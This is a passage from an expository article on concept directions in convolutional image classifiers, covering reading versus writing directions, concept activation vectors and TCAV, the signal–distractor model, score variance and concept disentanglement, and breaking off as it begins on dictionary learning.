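# Concept directions in convolutional networks and how constraints on feature manipulation change what they mean

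## Feature maps, concepts and directions in an image classifier

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list, such as "kitchen", "coast" or "police van". One long-standing design is the convolutional neural network, a stack of layers. The first layer turns pixels into numbers called activations, later layers turn those into further activations, and the last layer gives one score per class. Training uses labelled pictures to set the layers' weights. The labels name only the classes, not concepts such as a wheel or a patch of sky. Even so, a trained network often represents such concepts in a form simple enough to find, as directions in the vector space of its activations.

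One direction is used to read a concept out of the activations and another to write it in. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, proposed a way to find both directions without labelled examples. Part of their method changes the network's activations, and they tried two rules for how the activations may change.

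### From picture to class probabilities

Doumanoglou and colleagues studied ResNet18, an 18-layer network, trained to recognise scenes. Its last convolutional layer has 512 channels. For an image of the usual 224 by 224 pixels, this layer outputs a feature map, which is a block of numbers 7 high, 7 wide and 512 deep. In general, a feature map has size $H \times W \times D$, where $H$ is the height, $W$ the width and $D$ the number of channels.

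It can be divided by channel or by position. Each channel is a coarse 7-by-7 map of how strongly one learned pattern occurs in each part of the picture. Each of the 49 positions holds a vector of 512 numbers, one from every channel. This vector is called a patch embedding and is written $x$, or $x_p$ for the one at position $p$. The name is slightly loose, because in a deep layer the patch behind a position is a large region that overlaps those of neighbouring positions.

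The next step, global average pooling, replaces the 49 vectors by their mean:

$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_p x_p$$

A linear head then computes a score for each class $k$, the logit, from a weight vector $u_k$ and an offset $t_k$:

$$\ell_k = u_k^\top \bar{x} + t_k$$

Finally the softmax function turns logits into probabilities that add up to one, giving class $k$ the share $e^{\ell_k} / \sum_j e^{\ell_j}$.

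Because pooling and the head are both linear, moving a single patch embedding by a vector $\delta$ changes the logit of class $k$ by exactly $u_k^\top \delta / HW$. The effect depends on the direction of the move as well as its length, so a short move along $u_k$ changes the logit more than a long move perpendicular to $u_k$, which doesn't change it at all. The formula is exact only where nothing but pooling and a linear head follows. It fails in earlier layers and in VGG16, an older network with several nonlinear layers after its last convolution.

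### What counts as a concept

Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis, in *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (2024), define concepts as "abstractions that generalize from particular instances". These range from colour and orientation through texture to object parts and whole objects. They traced the class "tow truck" through VGG16 and found one group of activations for wheels and another for asphalt in the eighth convolutional layer. Both fed into a group in the ninth layer that represented a wheel on a road. In the last convolutional layer, the trucks and their surroundings (road, trees, the car under tow) both strongly influenced the final class, which shows that a concept can matter to a prediction without being part of the object that the class names.

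Researchers can choose a list of concepts in advance and collect labelled examples, or they can look for structure in the activations and then ask what it corresponds to. The second method can reveal concepts nobody thought to list, some of which may have no English name.

Much of this literature uses one dataset, Broden (the Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset), both for the first way and for checking the results of the second. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) assembled it in *Network Dissection* by merging five existing collections and adding colour names automatically. It has about 63,000 images and 1,197 concepts.

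| Category | Concepts | Average images per concept | What a label covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | 38 | whole image |
| Object | 584 | 491 | pixels |
| Part | 234 | 854 | pixels |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 | pixels |
| Texture | 47 | 140 | whole image |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 | pixels |

The category counts add up to more than 1,197, presumably because some words belong to two categories. A pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's left front leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". Bau and colleagues dropped any label with fewer than ten images, and they note that a network gets no credit for learning a sensible concept that Broden lacks. The evidence is also uneven, since thirty-eight images of a scene, each with one label for the whole picture, are much weaker evidence than tens of thousands of images with colour labels on every pixel.

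### Why a single channel is often a poor unit

A single channel sometimes comes close to standing for one concept. For example, Bau and colleagues show a unit in a scene classifier that responds to table lamps. They also applied a random rotation to the space of the 256 channels in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early and much-studied network. The number of distinct Broden concepts that matched some coordinate fell by 80 percent. The rotation loses no information, because a later layer could undo it and classify every picture as before. So something in training tends to align concepts with individual channels.

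However, a single channel can still respond to more than one concept. Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, describe channel 1660 in the penultimate layer of a ResNet-50, which fires strongly for both digital clocks and cauliflowers. They found that rather different sets of inputs from the layer below drive the channel in each case. When they split the channel in two according to those inputs, one half responded to clocks and barely to cauliflowers, and the other half did the reverse.

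A channel that responds to unrelated things is called polysemantic, and there are two common explanations for it. The network may use more concepts than it has channels and have to overlay them, which is called superposition. Or it may have enough channels to give each concept a separate direction, but those directions don't line up with the channels. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, points out that a polysemantic channel can't show which explanation is right, because rotating a set of perpendicular concept directions also makes the channels polysemantic, without any superposition. Under either explanation, the remedy is to look at combinations of channels.

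In *Net2Vec* (2018), Fong and Vedaldi measured how much combining channels helps in detecting concepts. They argued that at least some concepts must be spread over several channels, because a layer usually has far fewer channels than there are concepts in a complex scene. To test this, they ran Broden's images through AlexNet and built two detectors for each of the 682 concepts with pixel labels. The first was the single channel whose strongest activations best covered the labelled pixels. The second was a weighted sum of all the channels in the layer (each first reduced to "on" or "off"), with weights learned for that concept. They scored both on images held back from training. This is necessary because a single channel is a weighted sum with one nonzero weight, so the combination should almost automatically score higher on the training images.

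The combination of channels did at least as well as the best single channel for 91.6 percent of concepts in the first layer and 75.7 percent in the fifth. For some colours it scored up to four times higher. The concepts on which it did worse mostly had very few training images or were objects that filled less than one percent of the picture, so these cases look more like fitting problems than evidence for one-channel concepts.

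The number of channels a concept needed varied by type of concept. When Fong and Vedaldi used only the most heavily weighted channels of the fifth layer, accuracy at outlining the concept peaked at 8 channels for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Concepts also often shared channels. One channel responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows, and about 15 percent of first-layer channels were each the best single match for at least twenty concepts.

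Each set of learned weights is a vector with one entry per channel, so Fong and Vedaldi could add and subtract concepts. "Grass" plus "blue" minus "green" was closest to "sky", but the cosine similarity (1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones) was only 0.17. A more basic limit is that weights that detect a concept show that the information is present in the layer, but not whether the rest of the network uses it.

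### The linear representation hypothesis

The idea that concepts correspond to directions has a name, the linear representation hypothesis. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace its current popularity to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues on toy neural networks. Applied to a patch embedding, it comes to roughly this:

$$x = c + \alpha_1 s_1 + \alpha_2 s_2 + \dots + \text{(parts unrelated to these concepts)}$$

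Here $c$ is a constant vector, $s_1$ might be the direction for "sky", and $\alpha_1$ measures how much sky the patch contains. Adding sky to the patch moves the vector along $s_1$, whatever else the patch contains.

Lee and colleagues separate a strong version of the hypothesis, that every feature a network uses is a direction, from a weak version, that some are. The strong version looks false because some language models, for instance, arrange the days of the week in a circle. Hardly any result could refute the weak version. Lee and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis becomes testable only for a particular model, layer, concept and dataset. They also report a distinction, important here, between the claim that a linear formula can *measure* a concept and the claim that adding a fixed vector can *change* it.

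Most of the evidence in vision bears on measurement and comes from linear probes, which are linear classifiers fitted to the activations of a trained network. Probes on the upper layers do well at many tasks the network was never trained for, and Doumanoglou and colleagues cite this as the main support for the hypothesis. The architecture also gives a good reason to expect linear structure in the last layer. Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, note that when only pooling and a linear head remain, the network can use only what is already linearly separable. This reasoning hardly applies to earlier layers.

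But a successful probe shows only that a flat boundary separates patches with the concept from patches without it, not that adding the concept always moves the activations the same way. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, tested this stronger property in 46 vision models, including convolutional ones. One of their ten concepts was number, shown in handwritten digits, raised fingers, rendered spheres and dots. Within each kind of picture, they matched images of "two" with the most similar images of "three", subtracted the activations, and checked whether the differences pointed the same way more than expected by chance.

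Within one kind of picture, a concept's direction nearly always carried over, in 99.1 percent of tests over all concepts. Across kinds, it carried over in only 52.2 percent. The rate varied widely by concept. The direction from dog to horse carried over almost everywhere, but the direction from dry to wet did so in only 18.3 percent of cases. In one transformer trained as an ordinary classifier, the direction from clean to dirty failed to carry over in 11 of 12 pairings of carpets, kitchens, pools and rooms. Even within one kind of picture, the directions agreed only loosely, with typical cosine similarities around 0.5. These tests used one vector per image, so the results don't transfer directly to patch embeddings. Still, they suggest that "the direction for dirty" holds only over some range of pictures, and that the range is worth checking.

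### One direction or several

Some researchers doubt that a single direction is enough to represent a concept. Vielhaben and colleagues define a concept as a subspace, possibly with many dimensions, and treat single channels and single directions as special cases. They cluster patch embeddings so that each cluster lies close to its own subspace. They evaluate the resulting concepts by measuring the fraction of a class's weight vector $u_k$, by squared length, that lies within their span. In a ResNet-50, covering half of the squared length took, on average, 4.8 subspace concepts, compared with 146.7 one-dimensional concepts.

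The subspaces averaged 44.2 dimensions, so 4.8 of them use more than 200, which is more than the single directions needed. The gain from using subspaces is that there are fewer things to look at. The single directions also came from principal component analysis, which forces them to be perpendicular. Vielhaben and colleagues found this constraint harmful, since their perpendicular variants couldn't separate a golden retriever's head from its fur. The comparison therefore hardly applies to directions that are free to lie at any angle.

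Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, also use subspaces, but keep them perpendicular and choose them by how much each contributes to the prediction. For VGG16's class "basketball" they obtained four subspaces, which picked out the court, the outfits, the faces and the ball. They warn that a method based only on the statistics of activations may return subspaces that hardly affect the network's output, and this applies equally to single directions.

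A subspace makes it harder to define an intervention, though. With one direction, "more sky" means moving along that direction. In a subspace of 44 dimensions, there are many ways to increase the concept, and someone who wants to intervene has to pick one.

Even with one direction per concept, there can be more than one way to reduce a concept, and the choice can change how the concept appears to affect a class. Suppose activations have two coordinates and a detector reads a concept from the first, so its reading direction is $(1, 0)$. Suppose also that in real pictures, more of the concept raises both coordinates together, along $(1, 1)$, and that a class has the weight vector $(1, -1)$. The smallest change that lowers the detector's reading by one is to subtract $(1, 0)$. This lowers the class score by one, so the concept appears to support the class. Subtracting $(1, 1)$ also lowers the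 reading by one but leaves the class score unchanged, so the concept appears to be irrelevant.

Doumanoglou and colleagues' two rules for changing how much of a concept the activations hold differ in the route they take. One moves the activations by the shortest route, and the other permits only combinations of the estimated writing directions. In a two-dimensional example with numbers chosen to show the difference, the choice of rule changes the answer completely. Does the route also matter in a trained network with hundreds of channels, where the directions are themselves estimates?

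## Reading and writing directions, and how labelled examples give them

Whether the route matters in a trained network depends partly on how accurate the estimated directions are. The reading direction, written $w$, is also called the decoding direction or filter, and the writing direction, written $s$, is also called the encoding direction. Doumanoglou and colleagues use the inner product of $w$ with a patch embedding to find where in a picture the concept occurs. To see how the prediction responds to more of the concept, they move along $s$ and follow the change through the rest of the network.

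The distinction comes from brain research. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) describes two people who need different things from the same recordings. An engineer building a brain–computer interface for a paralysed patient wants to read a mental state accurately and needn't care which electrodes the reading comes from. A surgeon deciding where to cut has to know which electrodes pick up the relevant activity. Both might fit a linear classifier, but its weights could mislead the surgeon. An electrode that records none of the activity can still get a large weight, because the classifier uses it to subtract interference, such as a heartbeat, from another electrode's signal.

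### Signal and distractor

Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, carried this idea over to image classifiers. For one concept and one patch embedding, the model is

$$x = \alpha s + \beta d$$

The number $\alpha$ is the signal value, the amount of the concept in the patch. The vector $d$ is the distractor, and $\beta$ is its amount, which varies independently of $\alpha$. A distractor can be noise or another concept, such as water for a boat detector.

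Applying a filter $w$ to the patch gives

$$z = w^\top x = \alpha\, w^\top s + \beta\, w^\top d$$

$z$ equals $\alpha$ in every patch, whatever the value of $\beta$, only if $w^\top s = 1$ and $w^\top d = 0$. The first condition only sets the length and sign of $w$. The second makes the filter perpendicular to the distractor, so it usually points in a different direction from $s$.

Kindermans and colleagues use an example with two coordinates, in which $s = (1, 0)$ and $d = (1, 1)$. (The example at the end of the previous section had the opposite arrangement, with the concept written along the diagonal.) The filter that satisfies both conditions is $w = (1, -1)$. Take a patch with $\alpha = 3$ and $\beta = 2$:

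$$x = 3\,(1,0) + 2\,(1,1) = (5, 2), \qquad w^\top x = 5 - 2 = 3$$

The filter returns 3, the correct amount of the concept. Reading along $s$ itself would return 5, which is 3 units of concept plus 2 of distractor. Half of the filter's weight is on the second coordinate, which contains none of the concept. That weight measures the distractor so that the filter can cancel it.

If the distractor direction changes to $(1, 2)$ and the concept direction stays the same, the filter has to become $(1, -\tfrac{1}{2})$. If instead the concept direction changes to $(2, 1)$ and the distractor stays at $(1, 1)$, the old filter $(1, -1)$ still returns $\alpha$. So in this two-dimensional case the distractor alone fixes the direction of the filter. The encoding direction can't be worked out from the filter alone, because every vector of the form $s + c\,d$ is compatible with it.

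A linear classifier can even give its larger weight to a channel that holds no information about the class. Haufe and colleagues constructed two classes of measurements whose averages differ only in the first channel, with noise that is correlated between the channels. The first channel alone had a correlation of 0.83 with the class label, and the second had 0.04. The best linear classifier reached 0.92 with weights proportional to $(1, 2)$, so the second channel got twice the weight of the first.

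Filters and encoding directions sometimes coincide. If the only disturbance is noise of equal strength in all directions, no choice of angle can cancel it, so the best filter points along $s$. The best filter also points along $s$ when the distractor is perpendicular to $s$, even if the distractor is strong. The two directions differ when the distractor is structured and overlaps with the signal.

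A filter becomes a concept detector once it has a threshold $b$. The detector subtracts $b$ from $z$ and passes the result through the sigmoid function, which gives a number between 0 and 1. If this number is above one half, the detector classifies the concept as present in the patch.

### From a filter to an encoding direction

Although the filter alone doesn't determine $s$, the filter and a collection of patches together do. The idea is to look at how the activations change, on average, as the filter's output changes. With a filter that satisfies both conditions, $z = \alpha$, and so

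$$\operatorname{cov}[x, z] = \operatorname{cov}[\alpha s + \beta d,\ \alpha] = \operatorname{var}[\alpha]\, s + \operatorname{cov}[\beta, \alpha]\, d$$

Dividing by the variance of $z$ gives the estimator

$$\hat{s} = \frac{\operatorname{cov}[x, z]}{\operatorname{var}[z]} = s + \frac{\operatorname{cov}[\alpha, \beta]}{\operatorname{var}[\alpha]}\, d$$

If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are independent, the last term vanishes and $\hat{s} = s$. Four patches are enough to check this in the example:

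| $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | $x$ | $z = w^\top x$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | (3, 2) | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | (3, 0) | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | (5, 2) | 3 |

The mean of $z$ is 2 and its variance is 1. The first coordinate of $x$ has a covariance of 1 with $z$, and the second has a covariance of 0, so the estimate is $(1, 0)$, which is correct.

Now suppose the collection contained only the first and last patches, so that more of the concept always came with more of the distractor. The same calculation then gives $(2, 1)$, which is $s + d$. We can't detect the mistake using the filter, because $w^\top \hat{s} = 1$ holds for any estimate the formula produces.

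A bad filter also makes the estimate wrong. Using all four patches with the filter $(1, 0)$, which lets the distractor through, gives the estimate $(1, \tfrac{1}{2})$. Haufe and colleagues make the same point about their more general version of the formula. It converts any filter into a matching encoding direction, but that direction is only as correct as the filter.

Since $z = w^\top x$, the covariance in the numerator equals $\Sigma_x w$, where $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance matrix of the activations. A filter $w$ can therefore be treated as an encoding direction exactly when multiplying it by $\Sigma_x$ leaves its direction unchanged. Haufe and colleagues give uncorrelated channels as the condition, but for an arbitrary filter the channels also need equal variances, which is unlikely across the 512 channels of a trained layer.

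Kindermans and colleagues tested whether real networks are in this situation. They took VGG16, trained on ImageNet (a large collection of labelled photographs), and treated each neuron's weights as a filter and its output as $z$. They then subtracted an estimate of the signal from the neuron's input and measured how well the best linear readout of the remainder could predict $z$. If the estimate is good, the remainder contains little linear information about $z$, so the prediction is poor. They fitted the directions on one half of the training images, fitted the readout on the other half, and scored the result on 50,000 further images.

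Directions chosen at random removed almost none of the information. The neurons' own weights removed some in the first layer, but in higher layers they did hardly better than random directions. The covariance estimator removed much more in the convolutional layers but left a considerable correlation in the final, fully connected layers, where a version with separate directions for inputs that activate the neuron and inputs that don't worked best. This is good evidence that structured distractors are common inside the network, but the "concepts" here are whatever each neuron detects, and a person might not recognise them.

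The simple estimator did worse in a second experiment. Kindermans and colleagues used each method to rank small squares of an image by importance, then blanked out the squares in that order and measured how fast the predicted class's probability fell. The covariance estimator's ranking beat only a random order. The plain filters gave a better ranking, and the two-direction version of the estimator gave the best by a wide margin. So an estimator can find good directions for single neurons and still give a poor explanation when chained through many layers.

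### Concept activation vectors

The usual method for finding a direction for a concept that a person has in mind starts from labelled examples. Kim and colleagues introduced it in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). To study "striped", for example, a researcher collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, runs both through the network up to a chosen layer, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector, or CAV, is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points to the striped side. It often covers a layer's whole output for an image, with one entry for every channel at every position, whereas the filters above apply to one patch embedding at a time.

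As with any probe, good separation shows only that the information is there. To find out whether the network *uses* stripes to recognise zebras, Kim and colleagues added a test called TCAV, for "testing with CAVs". Let $a$ be the layer's activations for an image, $h_k(a)$ the logit of class $k$ and $v$ the CAV. The sensitivity of the logit to the concept is the slope of $h_k$ in the direction of $v$:

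$$S_k(a) = \nabla h_k(a)^\top v$$

The TCAV score is the fraction of images of class $k$ for which this slope is positive. If the score for the concept "striped" and the class "zebra" is near 1, a tiny step along the CAV raises the zebra logit for almost every zebra image. A score near 0 means the step almost always lowers the logit, and a score around 0.5 suggests no consistent effect.

Even two random sets of pictures give some boundary, so the score needs a significance test. *Explaining Explainability* (2024), by Nicolson and colleagues, describes the test. The researcher keeps the concept pictures fixed and trains many CAVs, each against a different random set, then trains other CAVs to separate one random set from another. A t-test compares the average scores of the two groups, and the concept counts as meaningful if the p-value is below 0.01. The average score of the random CAVs is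 often very close to 0.5.

Only pooling and a linear head follow the last convolutional layer of a network like ResNet18, so the gradient of a logit with respect to that layer is $u_k / HW$ at every position in every image. The sensitivity is then also the same for every image, and the score has to be exactly 0 or 1 unless the sensitivity is zero. A score of 1 in this layer therefore means much less than it seems to, because the score is determined only by the sign of one inner product.

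A more general problem is that TCAV steps along a CAV as if it were an encoding direction. A CAV is a filter, because it comes from a classifier trained to separate two sets. In the two-dimensional example, suppose a class has the weight vector $(0, -1)$. Adding more of the concept along $s = (1, 0)$ leaves the class's logit unchanged, but a step along the filter $(1, -1)$ raises it. TCAV with that filter would give the concept a score of 1 for a class whose logit the concept doesn't affect.

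*Interpretable Basis Decomposition*, which Zhou and colleagues published in 2018, uses concept filters in another way. It starts from the weight vector $u_k$ of a class and approximates it by a weighted sum of filters that linear classifiers have learned from Broden's labels:

$$u_k = c_1 w_1 + c_2 w_2 + \dots + r$$

The remainder $r$ is the part that the chosen concepts can't express. Multiplying both sides by the pooled activations splits the logit into one contribution per concept, $c_i w_i^\top \bar{x}$, plus the contribution of $r$ and the class offset. These terms add up exactly to the logit, which is an advantage over a score based on signs.

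But contributions that sum exactly to the logit aren't necessarily causal effects. For the class vector $(0, -1)$ and the single filter $(1, -1)$, the best-fitting coefficient is $\tfrac{1}{2}$, and the remainder is $(-\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{1}{2})$. In the patch $(5, 2)$, the concept appears to contribute 1.5 to the logit. If the concept increases along $s$, its apparent contribution rises, the remainder's contribution falls by the same amount, and the logit doesn't change.

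### Averages instead of boundaries

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, proposed using the labels to estimate the encoding direction itself. Where the covariance estimator has the filter's output $z$, they put the concept label $t$:

$$v_{\text{pattern}} = \frac{\operatorname{cov}[x, t]}{\operatorname{var}[t]}$$

They call the result a pattern-CAV and the classifier's weight vector a filter-CAV. With yes-or-no labels the formula becomes very simple. Let $t$ be 1 for examples with the concept and 0 for the rest, let $\pi$ be the share with the concept, and let $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ be the average activations of the two groups. Then $\operatorname{cov}[x, t] = \pi(1-\pi)(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$ and $\operatorname{var}[t] = \pi(1-\pi)$, so

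$$v_{\text{pattern}} = \mu_+ - \mu_-$$

The pattern-CAV is the difference between the average of the concept examples and the average of the other examples. It needs no training and has no settings to tune. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) lists FastCAV as a separate option. FastCAV subtracts the average of *all* examples from the average of the concept examples, which changes only the length of the vector, so it finds the same direction.

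The two kinds of CAV have a close algebraic relation. A least-squares classifier with a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on large weights has the solution

$$v_{\text{filter}} = (\Sigma_x + \lambda I)^{-1} \operatorname{cov}[x, t]$$

The filter-CAV is the pattern-CAV multiplied by an inverse covariance matrix and rescaled. The multiplication cancels the distractors. As $\lambda$ grows, the matrix approaches a multiple of the identity, and the filter-CAV turns towards the pattern-CAV. How much their directions differ therefore depends on $\lambda$, which many users leave at its default value.

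That may help to explain why published results disagree. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) found that CAVs from several methods, including classifiers and the difference of means, were very similar, while Pahde and colleagues found them clearly different.

Pahde and colleagues also proved that filter-CAVs go wrong when a channel's units change and when the distractor's angle changes. Multiplying a channel by 1,000 makes its entry in both the encoding direction and the pattern-CAV 1,000 times larger. Its weight in an unpenalised logistic regression becomes 1,000 times smaller, which offsets the larger input. In the running example, the encoding direction would become $(1000, 0)$ and the filter $(0.001, -1)$, which are almost perpendicular. When they rotated a noisy distractor around a fixed concept direction, the filter-CAV turned with it, because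 this kept the spread of its readings small, while the pattern-CAV did not move.

### How far the directions diverge in trained networks

In a trained network nobody knows the true encoding direction of "wheel". Pahde and colleagues got around this by inserting concepts into pictures themselves. They used three datasets:

- ISIC2019, with 25,331 images of skin lesions. They printed a timestamp on 1 percent of the melanoma images.
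- A set of 12,611 X-rays of children's hands, labelled by bone age. They brightened 20 percent of the images in one of five age groups.
- FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds. They made ten classes with 500 training and 100 test images each. One part, such as a yellow beak of a certain shape, defined each class, and all other parts were random.

They trained VGG16, ResNet18 and EfficientNet-B0 on each. For the test, they made pairs of images that differed only in the concept, such as the same lesion with and without a timestamp. For the birds, the image without the concept had another version of the same part instead. They treated the difference between the two activations as the true direction for that image, computed its cosine similarity with each CAV, and averaged over the images.

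In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, and on all three datasets, the pattern-CAV was closer to the true direction than the filter-CAV from a support vector machine, the most common classifier for this purpose. The filter-CAV was better at telling apart images with and without the concept. The other two networks showed the same trend. Rescaling the channels beforehand brought the filter-CAVs closer to the true direction, but the pattern-CAVs were still closer.

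This is what the signal–distractor model predicts, and it's the most direct evidence that the distinction matters in practice. However, the set-up suits the pattern-CAV. The experimenters chose which pictures got a timestamp, so the concept was unlikely to be correlated with other content, at least within a class. In ordinary photographs, concepts tend to occur with other content. The directions were also scored against a difference between activations with and without the concept, which is the same kind of quantity the pattern-CAV estimates from unpaired images. This is the right comparison for an encoding direction, but a filter that scores badly on it may still be excellent for reading the concept from activations.

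Pahde and colleagues tested whether this difference changes the conclusions people draw about a network. They began in two dimensions, with the same class vector and concept direction as in the example at the end of the previous section, where the concept has no effect on the class. The pattern-CAV gave a sensitivity of zero at every angle of the distractor. The sensitivity along the filter-CAV changed with that angle and could be positive or negative, so the distractor could make the concept appear to affect the class.

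They then turned to the birds, where each class had only one reliable feature, so they knew what the networks had to rely on. They measured how far the TCAV score for that feature was from its neutral value of 0.5. The best possible result was a distance of 0.5. Averaged over the ten classes, pattern-CAVs reached this maximum for both VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0. None of the four kinds of filter-CAV did so for both networks. In VGG16, the filter-CAVs for some wings picked up so much noise that the overall sensitivity had the wrong sign.

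For ResNet18, every method scored a perfect 0.5. If the CAVs were fitted to the output of the last block, the constant gradient explains this, since any direction would get a score of 0 or 1. Pahde and colleagues report that the sensitivity in this network was spread over all 49 positions of the feature map rather than concentrated on the defining part, which fits the explanation. In that case, the perfect scores aren't evidence that the directions are good. The measure also ignores the sign, so a CAV that made a class's only defining feature count against the class in every image would still score 0.5.

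Pahde and colleagues found pattern-CAVs better for testing sensitivity and for making a network stop relying on an unwanted feature, but they advise using filter-CAVs to decide whether a concept is present in an image.

### Scores that change from run to run

The random pictures in a CAV's training set are a separate source of error, because drawing different ones changes the CAV and its TCAV score. Wenkmann and Garreau describe a user who gets a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next, and so can't tell whether the concept supports the class or has no effect.

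They proved, under mild conditions, that the variance of a CAV falls in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random examples. They confirmed this by training 50 CAVs at each of several values of $N$ between 10 and 300, for images, tables, text, and images combined with text. The difference of means was the most stable method for a given amount of computing time. According to earlier work they cite, it is also about 46 times faster to compute than a classifier.

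In most settings, the variance of the TCAV score fell at first and then levelled off, even as the CAV itself kept getting more precise. This happens because the score depends only on the sign of each image's sensitivity. For some images the true sensitivity is zero or nearly zero, so a tiny error in the CAV can flip the sign. More data makes the error smaller but doesn't make a flip less likely when the true value is exactly zero. In a last layer with a constant gradient, the signs for all images flip together, so the score of a neutral concept jumps between 0 and 1.

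Wenkmann and Garreau recommend splitting the random examples into several batches, training one CAV per batch and averaging the scores. Schnoor and colleagues recommend the opposite: train one CAV on everything and replace the count of signs with something smoother. For each image they divide the sensitivity by its standard deviation $\tau$ over repeated draws of the training examples, and average

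$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{S_k(a)}{\tau}\right)$$

over the images of the class, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. An image with a sensitivity close to zero now contributes about one half instead of a confident 0 or 1. If the errors are normally distributed and nothing is known about the sensitivity beforehand, each term is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive.

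In their model, which piece of advice works better for a single image depends on whether the concept has an effect. If it has none, one CAV trained on all the data gives a vote of 0 or 1 at random, with a variance of 0.25 however many examples there are. Averaging over five batches lowers the variance to 0.05. Now suppose the concept has a positive effect, two standard errors above zero when one CAV uses all the data. That CAV's vote is positive 98 percent of the time. Splitting the data into five batches makes each CAV noisier, so the average vote drops to 81 percent and the variance rises from about 0.022 to 0.030.

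So Wenkmann and Garreau's advice makes sense for someone who keeps the original score and worries about borderline concepts. The smooth score is the better fix because it addresses the cause and uses all the data, though it requires an estimate of $\tau$ for each image and the guarantees depend on the normal approximation. Neither fix corrects the direction, so a filter-CAV trained on a huge random set is very stable but can still be the wrong direction to move along.

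### Concepts that occur together

The estimator's formula shows that if the amount of the concept correlates with the amount of something else, the pattern-CAV will include part of that other thing's direction. This is why the four-patch example gave $(2, 1)$ instead of $(1, 0)$, and more data with the same correlation wouldn't have corrected the error.

Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) show this with real pictures in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*. They computed pattern-CAVs for the 40 labelled attributes of CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. "Beard" and "necktie" had similar directions, because both occur mostly in pictures of men. "Smiling", "high cheekbones" and "mouth slightly open" formed another group. When they added the necktie direction to the internal code of an image generator, the people in the pictures got neckties, but also moustaches and glasses.

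Their remedy is to fit all CAVs together, with a penalty for any pair that isn't perpendicular. If the rows of a matrix $C$ are the $n$ CAVs, scaled to length one, the penalty is

$$\lVert C C^\top - I_n \rVert_F^2$$

which is the sum of the squared cosine similarities between different CAVs, with each pair counted twice. A weight sets how much the penalty counts against the original goal of fitting the labels. After 300 rounds of fitting, the CAVs for VGG16 and ResNet18 were perpendicular or nearly so, and they still separated images with and without each attribute almost as well as before. With too large a weight, this ability collapsed. Individual attributes fared differently: in VGG16 "pale skin" gained the most and "young" lost the most. In the image generator, the new necktie direction added a necktie and left the rest of the face mostly alone.

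The pictures are persuasive, but the penalty assumes that the network writes different concepts along perpendicular directions. Pushing the estimates for neckties and beards apart makes them more accurate if that assumption holds and the estimates overlap only because the two appear together in the photographs, but it introduces an error if the network's encoding directions aren't perpendicular. Beards and moustaches are both facial hair, so it would be odd if a network wrote them in unrelated ways. Vielhaben and colleagues found that perpendicular directions couldn't separate a dog's head from its fur, which suggests the penalty could cause similar trouble.

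The check on accuracy is also doubtful. Erogullari and colleagues use the ability to separate images as a stand-in for having the right direction, but Pahde and colleagues had found that filters are better at separating images and patterns are better at giving the right direction. The signal–distractor model requires a *filter* to be perpendicular to the directions of other concepts. This might be why separation improved slightly at the start of the fitting. If so, the CAVs were becoming better for reading concepts, which doesn't show that they were becoming better for writing them.

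Another option is to predict the activations from the beard and necktie labels jointly, which doesn't assume that the two directions are perpendicular. Haufe and colleagues' general formula amounts to this when there are several factors. What a beard adds on its own can then be estimated using the men with beards but no neckties. This only works for concepts that have labels and don't always occur together. A correlated concept that nobody labelled, such as a suit jacket, still affects the result.

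### The price of labels

Every method in this section requires someone to choose a concept first and then find examples of it. Pictures of the concept are scarce, even in Broden, though random pictures are easy to get. Finding directions for patch embeddings requires more detailed labels, because a label for the whole picture doesn't show which of the 49 positions contain the concept.

The direction also depends on the choice of examples. Wenkmann and Garreau summarise earlier findings that CAVs for the same concept can have low cosine similarity if they come from different datasets, and that the direction can depend on where in the picture the concept appears. Similarly, Sonthalia and colleagues found that a direction often fails to carry over from one kind of picture to another. For example, a CAV for "striped" learned from photographs of fabric may not be the direction that matters for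 zebras.

The most serious drawback is that researchers can test only for concepts that are already on the list. If every listed concept has a low TCAV score, they still don't know what the network relies on instead. Some lesion images in ISIC2019 contain band-aids, rulers or ink marks, and Pahde and colleagues could compute directions for these only because people had already noticed them.

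## Finding directions by reconstructing activations

Researchers without a list of concepts can use the activations alone to look for a set of directions whose weighted sums reconstruct those activations. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) splits such work into two steps, finding the concepts and estimating how much each one matters to the prediction. It treats the first step as dictionary learning, where the "dictionary" is the set of directions.

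For patch embeddings $x_p$, the goal is to minimise the reconstruction error

$$\sum_p \Big\lVert x_p - c - \sum_{i=1}^{I} \hat\alpha_{p,i}\, s_i \Big\rVert^2$$

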